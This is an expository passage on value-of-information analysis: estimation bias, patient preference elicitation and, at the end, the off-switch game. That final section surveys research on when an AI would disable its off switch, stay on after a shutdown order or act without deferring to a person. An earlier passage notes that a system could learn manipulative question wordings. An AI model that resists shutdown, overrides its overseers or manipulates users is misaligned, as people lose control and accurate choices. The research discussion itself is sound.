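Suppose two options are equally good, and a system estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. If the system picks the option with the higher estimate, that estimate is too high by $s/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about 0.56$s$. Choosing between the two therefore appears to offer a gain although there is none. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example with three equal options, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, the overstatement is 0.85$s$.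 The overstatement shrinks as the true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed when they corrected their simulations in 2007.

EVSI is vulnerable because the calculation picks the best action after every simulated reply. In the flight problem, asking again after "price" has no value. But suppose the assistant estimates each flight's value after a reply by drawing a few imaginary users from its posterior, and knows the value of acting now exactly. On average it would get these figures:

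| Imaginary users per reply | Apparent EVSI of the repeated question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

With one imaginary user per reply, the program always picks the best flight for that user, so it computes the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) whatever the question is. With one or two imaginary users per reply, the worthless question appears to be worth more than its cost of 0.5.

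*Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations* (Oakley, Brennan and colleagues, 2010) measured this bias in a model comparing two drugs. Learning the response rate to one drug was worth about $199 per patient. The estimate was about $205 too high with ten inner draws and about $3 too high with 500. Adding more outer draws does not reduce the bias, because it affects each of them.

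Oakley and colleagues propose a pilot of 630 model runs, 30 at each of 21 values of the unknown. From these, the analyst estimates how much the average net benefits would vary at a given number of inner draws, and simulates how far the highest would overshoot. For a model of multiple sclerosis that took seven seconds per run, the pilot showed that an accurate answer would need about a million runs, or 81 days, so they switched to a fast statistical approximation of the model.

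The error can also go the other way. Goda points out that a simple EVPI estimate tends to be too low, because the formula subtracts the value of acting now, and that is the maximum that gets overstated. Goda removes the bias by adding a series of corrections to a crude estimate, each for a larger number of draws. The series is endless, so the program picks one correction at random and divides it by the probability of picking it, which makes the estimate correct on average.

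When the noise comes from poor evidence about the options rather than too few draws, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the adjustment moves each estimate halfway to that value. Too few inner draws make a system ask too much, so they can't explain Olayinka's zeros.

### Priors that are too narrow

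Overconfidence makes a system stop asking too early. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, has a simple example with two options and two possible states. Each option gains 1 in its own state and loses 1 in the other. If the first state has probability $x$, then

$$\text{EVPI} = 1 - |2x - 1|.$$

This is 1 when the states are equally likely, 0.2 when $x$ is 0.9 and 0.02 when it is 0.99.

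Suppose the flight assistant starts out 95% sure that its users care about price, when the right figure is still 60%. It calculates an EVPI of 0.45, too low to justify a question, and books flight A for everyone. Its users actually lose 3.6 on average because it lacks information, and one question would have recovered 2.04 of that. Since the assistant never asks, it never gets a reply that could correct its prior. Even if it did ask, a single answer of "time" would leave it 83% sure of "price", and it would still book A.

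To check the forecasts, Olayinka compared the predicted gains from personalising with the actual gains for people the system had not seen. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the actual gains contained between 89% and 92% for three of the four methods, and 95% for the fourth. The intervals for those three methods were therefore somewhat too narrow, which would lower the EVSI. But the forecasts also overstated the chance that an adapter would bring a gain above 0.01, which favours buying labels. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the zeros.

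The forecasts of harm were worse, and for every method they were less accurate than predicting the average rate of harm for everyone. Among the wearers with the highest predicted risk from retraining both the adapter and the last layer, the predicted chance of harm was about 88%, while the actual rate was about 13%. EVSI has little meaning for an individual when the probabilities used to calculate it are this inaccurate. An assistant that takes its prior from a language model has the same problem if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

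Another remedy is to ask a small random share of users even when the calculation comes out against asking. This is a small burden on those users, but their answers can reveal that the prior is wrong.

### Unknowns that matter only together

In the flight problem, the separate values of learning the user's taste and their frequent-flyer status added up to slightly more than the value of learning both. In other problems, the sum can be far too low. Suppose an assistant can flip a setting or leave it alone, but doesn't know whether the setting is on or whether the user wants it on. For each question, yes and no are equally likely. Flipping the setting gains 1 if it was wrong and loses 1 if it was right. Leaving it alone is worth 0.

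Learning only the setting's current position, or only what the user wants, is worth nothing, since flipping the setting is still as likely to hurt as to help. Learning both is worth 0.5, because in half of cases the assistant then flips the setting and gains 1. An assistant that valued each question separately would rank both last and ask neither.

Applied studies rarely show such a clean case, but information about all the inputs together can be worth much more than information about any one group. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* compares eight ways of treating elderly patients after a stroke. The most valuable group of inputs, the early outcomes under one combination of drugs, had an EVPPI of €3,353 per person. Perfect information about all the inputs was worth €8,959. A new study of early outcomes under all eight treatments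 was worth up to €7,549, more than twice the EVPPI of early outcomes under any one treatment.

The remedy is to value related unknowns as a group. Jackson and colleagues do this by fitting a single regression with every unknown in the group as a predictor. But ten unknowns form 1,023 possible groups, so in practice someone has to judge which unknowns are likely to interact. For an assistant, the obvious candidates are unknowns that affect the same choice.

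### Options and considerations missing from the model

A model that leaves out an option assigns no value to information that would lead someone to choose that option. Suppose a train is worth 16 to one user in ten and 2 to everyone else. The average is 3.4, so without more information flight A, worth 6, is still the best choice. But a reliable answer about trains would be worth 1, twice the cost of asking, because one user in ten would gain 10. If the assistant's list contains only the two flights, the calculated EVSI of the same question is zero.

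Leaving out a consideration has a similar effect. In the earlier funeral example, an assistant that had not considered the possibility of a funeral would calculate an EVPI of 0.45 instead of 5.45.

The sensor study also considered a limited list of options. All four methods made small changes to a fixed network, and Olayinka notes that retraining the whole network might bring larger gains. An earlier study of the same 47 people also suggests that larger gains are possible. In that study, adapters trained on six labels raised the average F1 from 0.880 to 0.926 and helped 41 of the 47. At Olayinka's main costs, a gain of that size would have exceeded the combined cost of labels, computing and penalties by about 0.038. The comparison is loose, because the two studies prepared and tested their models differently and Olayinka started from a stronger general model. Still, the conclusion that labels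 are not worth buying holds only for the personalisation methods in the calculation.

Health economists call this structural uncertainty. Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley add a "discrepancy" term to the model, which is a probability distribution for how far the model's output may be from the truth. Analysts can then estimate how much a better model would be worth. If there are a few rival models and good grounds for weighting them, Iskandar recommends averaging over them and calculating the value of information as usual. Neither method can be used to identify the missing train. An assistant can at least ask an open question, such as "is there anything else I should consider?", but to estimate the question's value it needs some estimate of how often such questions have turned up something important.

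### Costs, horizons and later decisions

Koffijberg et al. (2018), in *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates*, reviewed the choices analysts make before they start calculating, and grouped them under seven headings so that studies could report them consistently. These choices can change the estimates a lot. In *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*, a further trial could be worth at most £37 million to £170 million over ten years, or £8 million to £36 million over two years, depending on the price put on health. Vervaart reports that analysts have used time horizons from 5 to 15 years and advises testing how much the result depends on the horizon chosen.

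The estimate can depend just as much on whose costs the analyst counts. *Value of information analysis of an early intervention for subthreshold panic disorder* put the EVPI at €652 per person when counting only healthcare costs and €148 when counting costs to society. Early treatment was the better choice either way, but including the wider costs made the case for it clearer, so there was less to gain from further research.

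Delay reduces the number of decisions that an answer can improve. *Time and Expected Value of Sample Information Wait for No Patient* shows that analysts should exclude everyone treated before a trial reports its results, including patients outside the trial, from the count of patients who can benefit from those results. The same applies to an assistant that keeps working while it waits for an answer. If it makes three of ten bookings before the user replies, the answer can improve only seven, and the net benefit of the opening question falls from 19.9 to 13.8.

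In the sensor study, the label price of 0.001 depends on an unstated assumption about how long the wearer will use the device. The wearer provides a label once, but any gain in accuracy lasts as long as they use the device. If they use it for ten times as long as the price assumes, the price should be 0.0001, which is in the range where giving everyone an adapter was sometimes the best option. Olayinka fixed the main costs before computing any EVSI and reported the results for the whole grid. This is the best remedy when nobody knows the right price, because readers can find the setting closest to their own case.

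### Several defensible priors

Sometimes the evidence supports more than one prior and gives no reason to choose between them. Iskandar examined this in a version of the chemotherapy model with twelve priors, formed by combining three readings of the evidence on the treatment's effect, two sources for the risk of hospital care and two for the risk of death in hospital. The reference prior gave an EVPI of £329 per patient. Across the twelve priors and all mixtures of them, the EVPI ranged from £84 to £514. Some of these priors favoured the new treatment, while others favoured standard care.

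Checking only the twelve original priors would have given a maximum of £349. The £514 came from a mixture of two priors that favoured opposite treatments, because the treatments tied under that mixture and information is most valuable near a tie. For EVPI, one of the original priors always gives the lowest value, and a short optimisation finds the highest. For EVPPI and EVSI, mixtures can give both the lowest and the highest values.

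The same thing happens in the flight problem. If the assistant knows only that the probability of "price" is between 0.3 and 0.9, the EVPI is 2.1 at the lower limit, 3.9 at the tie in between, and 0.9 at the upper limit. The EVSI of the opening question ranges from 0 to 2.4. If asking costs 0.5, the assistant can't tell whether the question is worth asking without a more precise probability.

Iskandar advises comparing the whole range with the cost. In the chemotherapy example, perfect information is worth buying at £50 per patient but not at £800, whichever prior is right. At £250 it appears worth buying under the reference prior, but the evidence is not enough to decide.

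A decision maker who has several priors and must still act needs a rule for choosing. One cautious rule picks the option with the highest average payoff under its worst prior. In Iskandar's two-state example, if any value of $x$ is possible, each option has a worst case of −1, while perfect information guarantees 1. Information is therefore worth 2 under this rule, although no single prior gives an EVPI above 1. The ends of the EVPI range therefore do not show what information is worth to a cautious decision maker.

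Under the cautious rule, even free information can do harm if the system has to act on it. Suppose the assistant with the setting has two candidate priors, one on which the setting is always right and one on which it is always wrong. If the assistant must flip the setting in one position and leave it in the other, its worst-case average is −0.5. It could guarantee 0 by leaving the setting alone whatever its position. Iskandar proves that information never has negative value under this rule as long as the decision maker is free to ignore it.

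### When the unknown is a preference

Olayinka's system asked about facts, such as whether a wearer was cooking, and the study could check its forecasts of the gains against 1,880 measured results. An assistant that books flight A seldom learns whether the user would have preferred flight B, because many people accept a mediocre booking without complaint. With so little feedback, a narrow prior about a preference can survive much longer. There is also less evidence for choosing between several plausible priors, so wide ranges of value are likely to be common.

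Missing considerations are probably a bigger problem too. Specialists know the fairly short list of treatments for an illness, while a traveller may care about a funeral, a bad knee or a cousin in the city where the flight stops. Some people work out what they want only when asked, so no earlier data could have contained the answer.

The burden of asking depends partly on the user's own preferences. A health service can get a quote for a trial, but users differ in how much they mind being interrupted, and asking them about it interrupts them again. An assistant can learn something from whether people answer, skip or switch off its questions, though someone who skips a question may be busy rather than annoyed.

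There is no similar reason to expect more trouble from noisy maximisation. Running too few simulations causes it, and a model of one user's choice between a few options usually needs little enough computation to run many times. It is also unclear whether preferences interact more than clinical inputs do. When they do interact, an assistant can ask about both parts in one question, such as "is dark mode on now, and do you want it on?"

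## Asking patients what they value before choosing a treatment

Two patients with the same illness and the same chances can reasonably want different treatments, because they care about different outcomes. Health services mostly ignore this. According to Espinoza's *Heterogeneity in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2012), analysts usually take average values from a survey and treat them as if they were known exactly. In an early exception, Nease and Owens showed in 1994 that treating mild hypertension according to each patient's own values was cost-effective compared with using averages.

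In 2007 Anirban Basu and David Meltzer proposed a general measure called the expected value of individualized care (EVIC). It is the expected gain from learning what each patient values and choosing their treatment accordingly, instead of giving everyone the treatment that is best on average.

### Average effects and individual values

In an invented example, men with early prostate cancer can have surgery or "watchful waiting", in which doctors only monitor the tumour. Men who wait live 11 more years in good health. Men who have surgery live 12 more years, but half of them have lasting sexual problems. Let $u$ be the value of a year with these problems, where 1 is a year in full health and 0 is death. Surgery is worth 12 × (0.5 + 0.5$u$), or 6 + 6$u$ QALYs, and waiting is worth 11.

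Half of the men put $u$ at 0.95 and the other half at 0.65. At the average of 0.80, surgery is worth 10.8 QALYs, so a service that uses the average recommends waiting. But surgery is worth 11.7 QALYs to the men who put $u$ at 0.95, and they each lose 0.7 QALYs by waiting. They are half of the patients, so the EVIC is 0.35 QALYs per patient.

The service may also be unsure how long men live after surgery. Suppose the true average is equally likely to be 11.5 or 12.5 years. If every man has to get the same treatment, a trial that settled the question would be worth 0.125 QALYs per patient, because the service would switch to surgery if the figure were 12.5. But if doctors ask each man what he values, the trial is worth nothing, because men in the first group do better with surgery even at 11.5 years and men in the second group do better waiting even at 12.5.

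With $NB(d,\theta)$ for the net benefit of treatment $d$ to a patient with values $\theta$, Basu and Meltzer's formula is

$$\text{EVIC} = E_\theta\Big[\max_d NB(d,\theta)\Big] - \max_d E_\theta\big[NB(d,\theta)\big].$$

This has the same form as the EVPI, but the distribution of $\theta$ means something different. In the EVPI of a trial, $\theta$ is a single fact, such as the average effect of a drug, and its distribution describes how unsure the service is. In the EVIC, $\theta$ differs from patient to patient, and its distribution describes how common each set of values is. A large trial can bring the EVPI close to zero without changing the EVIC. Asking about values also takes repeated effort, because doctors have to do it with each new patient, while one trial informs the treatment of every later patient.

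The formulas for EVIC and EVPI are similar, which caused some confusion. In *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, van Gestel, Grutters and colleagues applied EVIC to glaucoma and argued that neither measure predicts the other. But Basu and Meltzer had already published a broader definition of EVIC that includes EVPI. Espinoza attributes the discrepancy to the broader definition's assumption of unlimited data on every kind of patient, which nobody has. As analysts calculate it in practice, EVIC reflects only how much patients differ.

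According to *Prioritizing Research in an Era of Personalized Medicine* (Heath and Pechlivanoglou, 2022), EVIC rests on the assumptions that patients differ only in their preferences and that how a patient values a state of health does not depend on the treatment received.

Analysts can extend the measure to other differences between patients, but even if the EVIC is high, doctors may be unable to realize that value. In the glaucoma study it was €580 per patient, but very little of that came from characteristics doctors could know when choosing a treatment. A test that predicted how fast the disease would progress would have been worthwhile only if developing and using it cost less than €130 per patient. Preferences are more promising because doctors can at least ask about them before treatment starts.

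### When the answer does not change the treatment

Basu and Meltzer's own example was prostate cancer. The EVIC was over $70 million if doctors and patients took the cost of treatment into account when choosing, and only $0.9 million if they chose whatever was best for the patient's health. In the second case, the formula is

$$\text{EVIC}_{\text{no cost}} = E_\theta\Big[B_{k(\theta)}(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}C_{k(\theta)}(\theta)\Big] - E_\theta\Big[B_{k}(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}C_{k}(\theta)\Big],$$

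where $B$ is the health benefit of a treatment, $C$ its cost and $\lambda$ the price of a QALY. The treatment $k(\theta)$ is the healthiest choice for this patient, and $k$ is the healthiest choice on average. Costs play no part in the choice, but the health service still has to pay them.

In the invented example, this can eliminate the value of asking. Suppose surgery costs £15,000 more than waiting and the service pays £20,000 per QALY. Surgery gives the men in the first group an extra 0.7 QALYs, worth £14,000. If the choice takes costs into account, no one has surgery and asking adds nothing. If it doesn't, half of the men have surgery and the service loses £1,000 on each operation, so asking is worth −£500 per patient before counting the time it takes.

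Asking is also worth less when the clinic does not always act on the answers, and worth nothing when it operates on every man whatever he says. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* uses a formula by Fenwick and colleagues to calculate the loss when only some patients get the better treatment. If a share $\rho$ of patients get it, the loss per patient is $(1-\rho)$ times the treatment's incremental net benefit. The same reasoning applies to acting on patients' answers. If surgery costs no more than waiting, but only 60% of the men who should have it get it, asking is worth 0.21 QALYs per patient instead of 0.35. So before designing better questions, a clinic should find out how often its doctors change a treatment plan because of what a patient tells them.

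### A system that chooses its own questions

The value of knowing a patient's preferences exactly is called EVIC, but learning them exactly would take a very long interview. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a system that advises pregnant women on prenatal testing and asks only as many questions as the decision requires.

A woman first chooses between two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, such as Down's syndrome, or no test. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling increases it more than amniocentesis, but is more accurate and can be done earlier in the pregnancy. After the result, she decides whether to end the pregnancy. The model describes each outcome by the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew, and whether she later has a successful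 pregnancy. This gives 108 combinations, of which more than 70 can occur in practice. Doctors had often recommended testing to all women over 35, but in this model the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

The usual way to measure such feelings is the standard gamble. An interviewer describes a health condition and offers an imaginary pill that cures it with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies $p$ until the patient can't decide whether to take the pill. If this happens at $p = 0.8$, the condition has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Finding this point takes several questions for each outcome, so an interview covering 70 outcomes would be exhausting.

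Chajewska and colleagues instead start with a prior based on the utilities of earlier patients. The system then repeats four steps.

1. It finds the best plan for the average utilities under its current probabilities. It can use averages here because the expected value of a plan is a weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes.
2. It estimates how much this plan would lose compared with the best plan for the woman's actual utilities, averaged over all the utilities she might have. If the expected loss is below a chosen threshold, it stops and recommends the plan.
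3. Otherwise, it picks the outcome and the value of $p$ for which a single gamble question has the highest value of information.
4. It asks that question and removes every utility that conflicts with the answer.

The next question is often about a different outcome, because the system has no interest in finding the exact utility of the first one.

In the surgery example, suppose the system's prior for $u$ is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. The system can ask whether $u$ is above or below some number, which Chajewska and colleagues call the split point. At every split point in the table, waiting is still the better choice on average for men whose $u$ is below it, so the value of the question comes from the men above it.

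| Split point | Share of men above it | Average value of surgery to them | Value of the question (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 88% | 10.95 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 11.10 | 0.075 |
| 0.83 | 42% | 11.50 | 0.208 |
| 0.90 | 25% | 11.70 | 0.175 |

The best split point is 0.83, where surgery and waiting are equally good. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best split point is always a value at which two plans tie, so the system only has to check those values. They also proved that, as one utility varies, the number of plans that can be best is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree. These results make the search manageable. The proofs assume that a woman's utilities for different outcomes are independent. When they are correlated, the system uses an approximation.

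The expected loss in step 2 is the EVPI of the woman's remaining unknown preferences. If the threshold equals the burden of one question, the system keeps asking as long as a worthwhile question remains. But it may also continue when the next question isn't worth asking, as the flight assistant would after the answer "price" if it looked only at the EVPI. Chajewska and colleagues note that the system could also subtract the mental effort of each question, which is greater when the choice is close or the topic changes.

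### How few questions it needed

Chajewska and colleagues used the utilities of 51 pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis, which Miriam Kuppermann and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. They built the prior from four fifths of the women, tested the system on the rest, and rotated the groups. They repeated the test for each possible age of the mother, because age changes the risks in the model, and assumed that utilities do not depend on age. The table shows ranges across ages, with losses on the scale from 0 to 1.

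| Stopping threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

Six to nine questions were therefore enough, on average, to choose almost as well as with complete knowledge of a woman's utilities. Most of the utilities hardly affect the choice, and *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* adds that the utility of an outcome that cannot occur is irrelevant. The paper names this system as the main earlier attempt to weigh the effort that questions take against the better decisions they allow.

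The system also tended to overestimate the expected loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than too few. But the threshold limits only the expected loss, and an individual's actual loss can be much larger. With the looser threshold, at least one woman would have lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 reduced the worst loss to 0.087 but required a few more questions, which seems worthwhile for a decision this serious.

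The test was easier than questioning real patients in one important way, because its answers came from utilities already on record and were always consistent. A real patient can misunderstand a gamble, and step 4 would then permanently rule out her actual utility. The data from 51 women were also too few to learn how utilities for different outcomes are related, so the published results treat them as unrelated.

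### Whether there is a fixed value to measure

Both EVIC and the adaptive system assume that a patient already has a utility for each outcome and that a good question reveals it. If so, different ways of asking should give about the same utility. Two common alternatives to the standard gamble are the time trade-off and the rating scale. In a time trade-off, the patient says how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years with the condition. An answer of eight years gives a utility of 0.8. On a rating scale, the patient marks a point on a line from worst to best.

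Chajewska and colleagues say it is well documented that different methods produce very different results for the same person. *The Paradigm Shift From Patient to Health Consumer* (van den Broek-Altenburg, 2025) lists the inconsistency between these three methods among the major shortcomings of the QALY. Part of the reason is that each method measures something besides how bad the patient finds the condition. A patient who is terrified of a small risk of death will refuse the pill even at a 95% chance of a cure, which makes the condition look mild. Someone who cares little about the distant future will readily give up years at the end of life, which makes the same condition look worse in a time trade-off. A rating scale doesn't require patients to give up anything.

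These differences can change the choice of treatment. In the surgery example, a man whose utility is 0.88 by standard gamble and 0.78 by time trade-off would have surgery based on one interview but wait based on the other.

Even a single method can give different results. Some interviewers lower $p$ in small steps and others alternate between high and low values, and Leslie Lenert and colleagues found in 1998 that the sequence affects the final utility. Utilities also predict choices poorly. Espinoza reports that when Mark Sculpher compared ways of allocating treatment in 1998, patients often didn't choose the treatment with the most expected QALYs for them. They may have cared about something the QALYs left out, or they may not have been maximising expected utility.

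A more radical explanation is that some preferences don't exist until someone asks about them. Few people have considered what chance of death they would accept to avoid incontinence, so they may have to work out an answer during the interview. Psychologists call preferences formed this way constructed preferences. This would explain why the question sequence affects patients' answers, but so would a bias in how patients report settled preferences.

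Decision aids are leaflets or websites that explain treatment options. Many of their designers want patients to form their views while answering questions, so they include exercises such as ranking outcomes or choosing between imaginary treatments. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues) covers 50 studies of exercises that turn patients' answers into numbers. Only 13 of the studies were experimental, nine of them randomised, and the evidence that the exercises improve decisions was limited and mixed.

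The studies most often measured how torn patients felt and whether their choices matched their stated values. An earlier review by Witteman and colleagues found a closer match when patients worked through an explicit exercise than when they only read or thought about the options. But if an exercise also shapes patients' values, a closer match does not show that they got better treatment, so the large gains in the prostate and prenatal models are still mostly predictions.

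### What a noisy response model can fix

One reply to these problems is to assume that people answer with some error. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, do this for recommender systems. If a person sees several options with utilities $u_1, u_2, \dots$, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

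where a larger $\tau$ means more random answers. With $\tau$ = 0.05, a patient picks the better of two options 73% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.05, and 98% of the time if they differ by 0.2. This fits the observation by Chajewska and colleagues that answers are least reliable near the point of indifference. It also means that one careless answer makes the true utility less likely without ruling it out, and later answers can correct the mistake.

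Vendrov and colleagues assume that, given a person's utilities, each answer is independent of the others, so their model doesn't correct errors that all the answers share. Suppose a condition's utility varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each answer gives a direct estimate of it with a random error of 0.08. Suppose also that the standard gamble shifts all of one patient's answers by the same unknown amount, typically 0.05. After ten answers, a system that ignored the shift would estimate its typical error at about 0.025 when it was really about 0.053, and would stop asking with far too much confidence.

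A better model includes the shift as another unknown, so it accounts for the limited value of repeating the same kind of question. Even an unlimited number of standard gambles would leave an error of about 0.045. Five standard gambles and five time trade-offs would reduce the error to 0.040, if the two methods have independent shifts of the same size that average out to zero. Researchers can measure how far the methods differ by asking the same people both kinds of question, but they can't check that the shifts average out to zero, because nobody has a separate measurement of the true utility. If both methods make a condition look milder than it is to the patient, comparing them won't reveal that.

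Constructed preferences, which people form while being asked, are a deeper problem because the person had no earlier preference to misreport. Suppose the man with utilities of 0.88 and 0.78 had no view before the interviews. The first interview may settle his opinion, and he may then be content with the treatment it leads to. More answers would give the system stronger evidence of his current view, but could not show that holding the other interview first would have been a mistake.

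The value-of-information formulas also fail here because they assume that questions reveal patients' preferences without changing them. If one wording leads men to rate the sexual problems at 0.90 instead of 0.80, the calculated value of surgery rises from 10.8 to 11.4 QALYs, although no one's health has improved. A system that learned which wordings lead to high ratings could start using questions to persuade patients to be satisfied.

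Disagreement between methods matters less when it leaves the treatment unchanged. A man with a utility of 0.95 by one method and 0.90 by the other should have surgery either way. In the prenatal study, the questions were on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference, so a shift of 0.05 would usually not have changed her answer. When two methods lead to different treatments, the doctor can show the patient both results and explain why they differ. The patient may still form a preference on the spot, but will at least know that the wording of the question affected the result.

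## A robot with an off switch, where deferring is buying information

A doctor who asks a patient about side effects can still recommend whatever treatment the doctor thinks best. A machine with an off switch has less freedom, because it can't overrule the person who presses the switch. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, therefore has a reason to disable its switch, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the robot's goal is to give a person what they want and the robot is unsure what that is.

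### Proposing an action and waiting

In the game, the robot is considering one action, which has value $u$ to the person. The person knows $u$, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot can act at once, for a value of $u$, or switch itself off, for a value of 0. It can also defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the person to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

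*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a software assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel instead, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

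A person who always judges correctly lets the robot act only when $u$ is positive, so the gain from deferring is

$$E[\max(u,0)] - \max(E[u],0).$$

This is the EVPI of the choice between acting and not acting. Alice's reply reveals only whether $u$ is above or below zero, which is all the robot needs to know to make the choice. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might harm.

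Deferring has value only because the person's choice depends on $u$. If lightning triggered the switch instead, the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives general advice that applies here, which is to make your act depend on the answer to a question.

The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If its belief about $u$ is normal with mean 1, the closed form used for clinical trials gives a gain of about 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, and about 0.004 when it is 0.5. In the second case, the robot still has no reason to disable its switch, but it should act without asking if asking lowers utility by even 0.01.

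### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. To model less extreme mistakes, they use the same kind of noisy response model as Vendrov and colleagues. The person approves an action with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more random decisions. With $\beta$ = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time . For a normal belief with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain from deferring is

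$$\sigma^2 E[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

A correction is a decision by the person that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss that would result if corrections were random. The first term offsets this loss, and grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the person's approval rises with $u$. The table gives the gain for a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Perfect judge | Fallible judge ($\beta$ = 1) |
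|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.083 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |

When the person can misjudge the action, their reply is sample information. The expected value of that information (EVSI) can't be negative if the robot is free to ignore the reply, but a robot that defers has to obey. If it would otherwise have acted, deferring helps only when a refusal would convince it that the action does more harm than good.

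Neth shows that even a small error rate can make deferring worse than acting. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's value is between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to a perfect Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41$\epsilon$, so Rob should book without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. At a 2% error rate, deferring is worth 39.68, while hearing Alice's reply and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of the answer. If the range is −40 to 60 instead, Rob should defer unless Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

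The burden on the person being asked also matters. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks for permission before it picks up each mug. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be too annoying to use. They also point out that in a game with many rounds, a robot told to shut down after one bad proposal has a reason to stay on and propose something else. They suggest giving the person a third reply, "wait", so that "shut down" means that nothing else is worth trying. In most of their examples, the disobedient robot pauses or looks for more information, which is much less dangerous than carrying out the action that the person refused.

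Some apparent mistakes come from the way the robot asks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who must choose between two options they can't compare. The person may choose differently on different days, and the robot will then mistake the inconsistency for poor judgement and have less reason to defer. A robot can avoid this by accepting "I can't choose between these" as an answer.

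### What the person doesn't know

Deferring can also be the wrong choice when the person reasons perfectly but lacks information the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, give an example in which a robot has a program for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the program is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely.

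| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, users learn nothing about the code from being asked. Users of version 1.0 refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to them on average, and users of version 2.0 approve. The average payoff is 1. The robot does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to 7/4.

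Garber and colleagues also prove that the user can safely make every decision if the robot can tell them everything it has observed. In this example, asking "may I run this modern code?" or "may I run this legacy code?" raises the average to 2. But a partial explanation doesn't always help. They found cases in which adding a limited communication channel, or giving the user more information, makes it optimal for the robot to defer less often.

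### When free information is not worth having

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth objects that an AI may not meet the theorem's conditions. The agent must maximise expected utility, and learning must not change its options or values. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

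An AI might not maximise expected utility, because its designers might want it to give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the weight is the square of that probability. An action gains 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses 1, and the person judges it wrongly 8% of the time. Deferring then gains 1 with probability 0.184, loses 1 with probability 0.064, and otherwise gains nothing, for an expected gain of 0.12. But its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.936² + 0.184², or about −0.09, which is less than the 0 from switching off, so the robot switches itself off without asking.

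In this game, such caution does not make a robot override people. If an expected-utility robot would defer rather than act, a cautious robot will not act alone either, because it gives extra weight to the losses that the person would prevent. But if being switched off were risky and acting were safe, the same caution could make the robot act without asking.

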